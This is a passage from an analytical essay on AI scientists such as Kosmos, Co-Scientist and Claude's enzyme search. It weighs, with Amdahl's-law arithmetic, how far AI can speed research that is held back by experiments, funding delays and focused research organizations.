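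Neither method involved timing people doing the same work. The first counts all 1,500 papers as read in full, although a specialist would skip most of them. The second relies on the judgment of collaborators who had already seen the findings. In three of the seven published runs, people had already obtained the main result, so somebody knew the question was worth asking.

Both estimates also leave out the time needed to check the reports and to collect the data. If a run produces 100 statements, about 20 will be wrong, and the user doesn't know which. The brain-cooling dataset came from 17 mice, and Kosmos did not speed up that experiment. Longer runs also seem to have diminishing returns by this measure, since quadrupling the cycles from five to 20 only about doubled the estimated human time.

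Kosmos plausibly does months' worth of reading and analysis in half a day. That would shorten a whole project by months only if reading and analysis were what limited its pace.

### The split with Edison Scientific

In November 2025, FutureHouse spun out a company, Edison Scientific, to develop and sell its AI scientist. Rodriques and White (2025) explain in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that users wanted far more capacity than the nonprofit could provide, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest. Rodriques and White did not think donations should pay for billing systems and customer support. Some of the staff and the public platform moved to Edison. FutureHouse kept its philanthropic money for basic research that has no other source of funds.

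In the March 2025 interview, Rodriques predicted that demand would eventually require a for-profit company, which followed less than eight months later. But he also said FutureHouse was a nonprofit so that it would not "end up in a commercialization cycle".

Edison soon had more money than a typical FRO. Its $70 million seed round, announced in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025), was well above the $50 million upper limit for Convergent's first projects. In May 2026 Edison announced a partnership with the drug company Incyte, described in *Building AI-Native Biopharma* (Rodriques, 2026).

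A month later Edison agreed to create new biotech companies with Population Health Partners, an incubator whose team built the obesity-drug company Metsera. Edison Scientific (2026) says the partners will start with a drug from the incubator's portfolio that is already in clinical development. They plan to use Kosmos throughout, from finding opportunities to drafting documents for regulators. In *Creating Novel Biotechs Focused on Population-Scale Diseases*, Rodriques (2026) also sees a chance to train a private model on the incubator's regulatory filings and toxicology studies, which general-purpose models have never been trained on.

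This complicates the public-goods argument. The unpublished toxicology data would improve a model for one partner, whereas EvE Bio collects similar data and gives it away. Anyone can download Robin's code, though it runs on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Edison offers Kosmos as a product with a free tier that helps academics, but the company could shrink that tier. Convergent promises free research use for academics and nonprofits, but the announcement of Edison contains no similar promise.

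The split could still be good for science. Donors paid for the early stage, when nobody knew whether an AI scientist was possible, and investors now pay to improve and distribute it. If FutureHouse spends its donations on open tools and basic biology, the public gets more than it would from a nonprofit that spent its time on customer support. Much depends on how the founders divide the work. When they announced the split, Rodriques and White were to run both organizations "for the time being", and they promised strict controls on conflicts of interest.

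### Who runs the experiment

Other AI scientists divide the work differently, most clearly in who does the physical experiments. Google's Co-Scientist leaves them to outside laboratories. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that generate hypotheses, criticize them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the best ones. Scientists set the goal and can step in at any point. Laboratory tests supported some of Co-Scientist's proposals, including drugs that killed leukemia cells in a dish. It also proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, which matched a result that one research group had not yet published.

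Google's broader evaluation is less persuasive. Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher ratings the longer it ran, but the system rated them itself, in its own tournament. When experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 problems, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

OpenScientist, like Kosmos, works with existing data. Its preprint, *OpenScientist*, reports that the system completes analyses in minutes that would take people weeks or months. *Nature Medicine* published the work in November 2026 as *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), with five case studies. In one, the system used blood proteins to build a model that predicted survival in patients whose data the team had held back, which is a stronger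 test than asking experts whether a result looks plausible. OpenScientist is open-source, and its lead author, Kaleigh Roberts, is a co-author of the Kosmos paper. If open versions can follow commercial ones this quickly, Edison's control of Kosmos matters less.

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes automated experiments on baker's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. A logic program searched a database of about 60,000 facts about the yeast for patterns, and a statistical model generated 1,933 hypotheses by linking those patterns to measurements of amino acids. Language models then designed experiments to test some of the hypotheses, and robots grew the yeast and measured its growth and chemistry. People prepared solutions, occasionally moved plates, carried files between machines that weren't on a network, and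 reviewed the experiments for safety.

The paper lists nine tested hypotheses, each predicting that a nutrient would change the yeast's resistance to some stress. In three, resistance changed in the predicted direction and a control showed that the effect was specific to that nutrient. Only one of the three, that the amino acid arginine makes caffeine more toxic to yeast, also correctly predicted how much of the nutrient would build up inside the cells. The system derived one of the other two from an earlier experiment's data, so it completed the loop from result to new hypothesis at least once. Such loops are still uncommon, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the evidence for them "still often anecdotal".

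The robots can do this because the experiments are so alike. In each one, they add a nutrient and a stressor to yeast and monitor its growth. Rodriques compares that kind of automation to a car assembly line, which is efficient for making cars but can't make a helicopter. He thinks basic research consists mostly of one-off experiments, so FutureHouse has been looking at humanoid robots that could work in an ordinary laboratory. He expects them to take longer to develop than AI reasoning did, because robots still struggle with simple tasks such as tilting a tube to the light to see what is in it.

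## Where AI-accelerated research is held up

Speeding up one stage of a project helps only in proportion to the time that stage used to take. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of a project's time goes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

A hypothetical ten-year project consists of six years of thinking and analysis and four years of experiments. AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, and an FRO's new instrument makes the experiments ten times faster.

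| | Thinking (years) | Experiments (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.5 |
| Instrument only | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 22 |

AI alone could make the project at most 2.5 times faster, because the four years of experiments would remain. With both, the project goes about 22 times faster, far more than the 3.8 times you get by multiplying the two separate gains. This is the best argument for treating AI and FROs as complements.

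The effect looks less dramatic when measured in years, since the instrument saves 3.6 years whether or not the team has AI. But a laboratory that used to finish one project per decade would finish two or three with AI alone, and about 22 with both AI and the instrument.

The calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another, that nothing else takes time and, most importantly, that the number of experiments stays fixed. If AI chose experiments so well that the team needed only half as many, AI alone would give a speed-up of 4.9. If AI instead produced so many plausible ideas that the team ran three times as many experiments, the project would take 12 years, longer than without AI, though the team would presumably learn more.

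### More ideas than anyone can test

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a policy essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that ideas are abundant and easy to produce, while tests are still slow and expensive. This is a notable concession, since the company makes agents that generate ideas. Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean. But people still have to absorb the results, and Thang Luong, who led work on the company's proof-writing system Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than mathematicians can review them.

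Robotic laboratories would help in some fields, but they are expensive and don't make cells grow any faster. Google DeepMind therefore also wants governments to open up their existing facilities, for instance by renting bench space to researchers with computational predictions to test.

Republic of Science points out that astronomers and particle physicists already have more hypotheses than they can test, so they meet to agree on which telescopes and accelerators to build next. A funder also takes less risk with an instrument than with a single idea, because the instrument can test many ideas. According to Republic of Science, more than 90 very large scientific facilities are under construction in China, and the United States could keep its lead in AI models without those models speeding up its science much.

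Biological tests are also less informative than proof checks. Zitnik describes the feedback as "sparse, delayed, and noisy", whereas in mathematics and program search a system can generate and score huge numbers of candidates with very little effort. Noise matters more as ideas become easier to generate. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true. A test that detects 80% of the true ones but also passes 5% of the false ones would pass about eight true hypotheses and 50 false ones, so only about one apparent success in seven would be real. Repeating the test independently on those 58 would leave about six true and two or three false. A laboratory that tests everything an AI system suggests will therefore spend much of its time on false leads, unless the suggestions are very good.

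### Unrewarded work and slow institutions

In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025, later published in *Patterns*), Channing and Ghosh put more of the blame on how scientists organize and reward their work. When hiring or granting tenure, universities give little credit for building datasets, although a good dataset can stay useful for decades and most models are soon out of date. Researchers keep data in incompatible formats because nobody rewards them for tidying it up. Specialists also want different things from a model. A biologist may want to know which interactions hold a protein together, while a machine-learning researcher may care only about the model's benchmark score.

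Focused research organizations (FROs) pay people to do work that would not earn them tenure, but each FRO can do so only for its own dataset and only until it closes.

Channing and Ghosh also distinguish prediction from understanding. They cite a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning the Newtonian forces behind them. A field could make and check predictions much faster without explaining much more, and a speedup calculated with Amdahl's law would not reflect that.

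Blekhman gives the most pessimistic diagnosis in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it succeeds at all. Research then waits on ethics approvals, data agreements between universities, breeding mice with the right genes, recruiting patients, and peer review. Blekhman points out that if reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

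That 5% is an illustration and leaves out data analysis, which Kosmos also automates and which can take up a large part of a project. The 60% in the table is also invented, and the true share must vary enormously between fields. The 22-fold result leaves out the delays Blekhman describes. If the ten-year project needs another two years of waiting for money and permission, and that wait stays the same, the speed-up from having both AI and the instrument drops from 22-fold to about five-fold.

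AI may even lengthen the wait. Google DeepMind reports that scientists are using AI to write more and more papers and grant applications, which adds to reviewers' workload.

Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform designs drugs. To meet the 24-hour target, the company built its own animal facility, got protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from the AI. That seems right, but it also means that a determined team can remove some of these delays with money and better organization.

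Blekhman accepts this and compares AI with office computers. Economists could not find the computers' effect in productivity statistics until the late 1990s, after firms had reorganized around them. Funders and universities would have to make similar changes, such as deciding on grants in weeks. An FRO avoids some of the delay by raising most of its budget at the start, but the laboratories that later use its tool still have to apply for grants.

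### Could better judgment get around the limits?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic. Blekhman quotes his prediction that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) uses his phrase for this, a "compressed 21st century", but admits that current models still invent results and get stuck on problems a specialist would find trivial.

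Amodei's numbers imply a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if no more than 10% of the work, measured by the time it takes now, continues at its old pace, even if AI does the rest instantly. Experiments and approvals almost certainly take up more than 10% of the time in biology. So faster thinking would not be enough, and AI would have to reduce the number of experiments or help people run them much faster.

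There is some evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade reaching a result about bacteria. Before they had published it, Google's Co-Scientist produced a list of five possible explanations within two days, with the right one at the top. If the team had started with that list, they would still have had to test the explanation, but could have skipped years of other experiments.

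In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If the two successes were distributed at random among the five drugs, both would be Co-Scientist's picks 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which cases to publicize.

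As a better check, a commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests including two or three low-ranked candidates in every screen. If they succeed as often as the top-ranked ones, the AI's ranking adds nothing. Robin's team could easily have done this, since it started with 30 ranked drugs and tested only the top five.

The most careful measurement comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. The system being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The test had eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human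 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt on each task served as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

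If AI were equally good at choosing biology experiments, the four years of experiments in the invented project would shrink to about 1.7, and AI alone would speed up the project by a factor of 5.6 instead of 2.5. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the speed-up would be 2.8 or 10. The instrument would then be less valuable, because it would save 1.6 years instead of 3.6.

TasteVal gives little reason to expect the same efficiency in biology, though. It covers only AI research, where the experiments are computer programs, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. An entire attempt fits into five days, less time than many single experiments on living cells. The systems were also given a problem to solve and did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. The time they need to match an expert's result has fallen sharply, but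 the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months throughout the period without accelerating.

### The enzyme search

A biology project from September 2026 shows both the speed and the limit of AI-accelerated research. Anthropic used Claude agents to search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists already use in many laboratory techniques. About 950 agents analyzed more than 200,000 sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports.

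*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, focuses on one family of these enzymes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, lies next to the enzyme's gene. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial repeats that led to modern gene editing. Conventional software sorts sequences by features a programmer chose in advance, so it can easily miss a pattern nobody thought to include. Yoon and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognizing the repeats as odd.

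If so, this counts against Channing and Ghosh's 2025 argument that AI systems could not recognize anomalies that challenge existing ideas. However, people still chose which family of enzymes to search.

The 950 agents could search so quickly partly because the data they needed already existed. Yoon and colleagues surveyed 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, drawn from databases that have grown so large because sequencing became cheap.

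Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Yoon and colleagues found that the repeats are highly active while the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, which suggests a function but does not identify it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still described the function as unknown after an October 28 edit, and no later result seems to have appeared. If finding the function takes two years of experiments, the 21-hour search would be about 0.1% of the project, and making the agents ten times faster would save 19 hours.

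Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. Anthropic says that Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that he suspects the discovery drew on his work. Perfil reports that the researchers involved say they have studied these structures since 2022.

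If Mestre is right about the match, the finding is less new. If he is right and Claude did not draw on his team's work, the finding is also more likely to be real. Comparing his team's four years with Claude's 21 hours would be unfair, because studying a system involves much more than spotting it.

### If AI outruns the FRO

An FRO also takes time to build its tool. A five-year FRO that started in April 2026, as the two British ones did, would finish in April 2031. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for the arrival of superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues and that TasteVal reflects how companies actually do AI research. Still, both dates fall before the FRO would finish. By then, AI might have transformed research without the FRO's help,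 or be able to build the same tool in a few months.

Marblestone conceded to Patel that a connectome will hardly matter if transformative AI comes within a few years, and the same applies to the work of other FROs. He continues his work because he doesn't think such an early arrival is very likely. He finds today's language models "weirdly different" from brains, so he doubts they are the final design, though he didn't strongly claim that they can't lead to transformative AI. If transformative AI takes about ten years, he thinks it will matter whether scientists already have maps of several mammals' brains.

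Marblestone gave this interview soon after NSF announced Tech Labs in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn date the acceleration on TasteVal to the same month, so his estimate predates most of the evidence for that acceleration.

His argument still holds if long timelines are uncertain. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes a $30 million FRO pointless, the FRO is still worth funding as long as it would otherwise produce more than $60 million of benefit. An FRO can also reduce the risk by releasing results along the way, as EvE Bio does with its data.

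The risk is probably greatest for FROs that mainly write software, since AI can already do much of that work. It is lower for those that collect physical measurements. Even a very capable AI system would have to wait for cells to grow, so it could start sooner if someone had already collected the data. Collecting the data in advance would help less if AI quickly found much faster ways to measure.

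A related objection is that general models will make specialized scientific ones obsolete. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls systems like AlphaFold "natural law models" when they learn from experiments or physics simulations instead of mostly from text. The objection draws on the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, the observation that general methods tend to overtake specialized ones as computing power grows. If that happens in science, a dataset built for one specialized model could look like a waste of money.

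IFP replies that specialized models are useful now, and that general models will need the same datasets, whether for training, fine-tuning or analysis. The second point is stronger because it holds whichever kind of model researchers end up using. It is weaker for a dataset whose size or format suits only one design, and a general model that learned from far fewer examples might not need such a large dataset. IFP also advocates for X-Labs and recommends funding FROs, so it has a stake in the answer. But the enzyme search fits its argument well, because Claude, a general model, found the repeats in public databases that people had spent decades filling.
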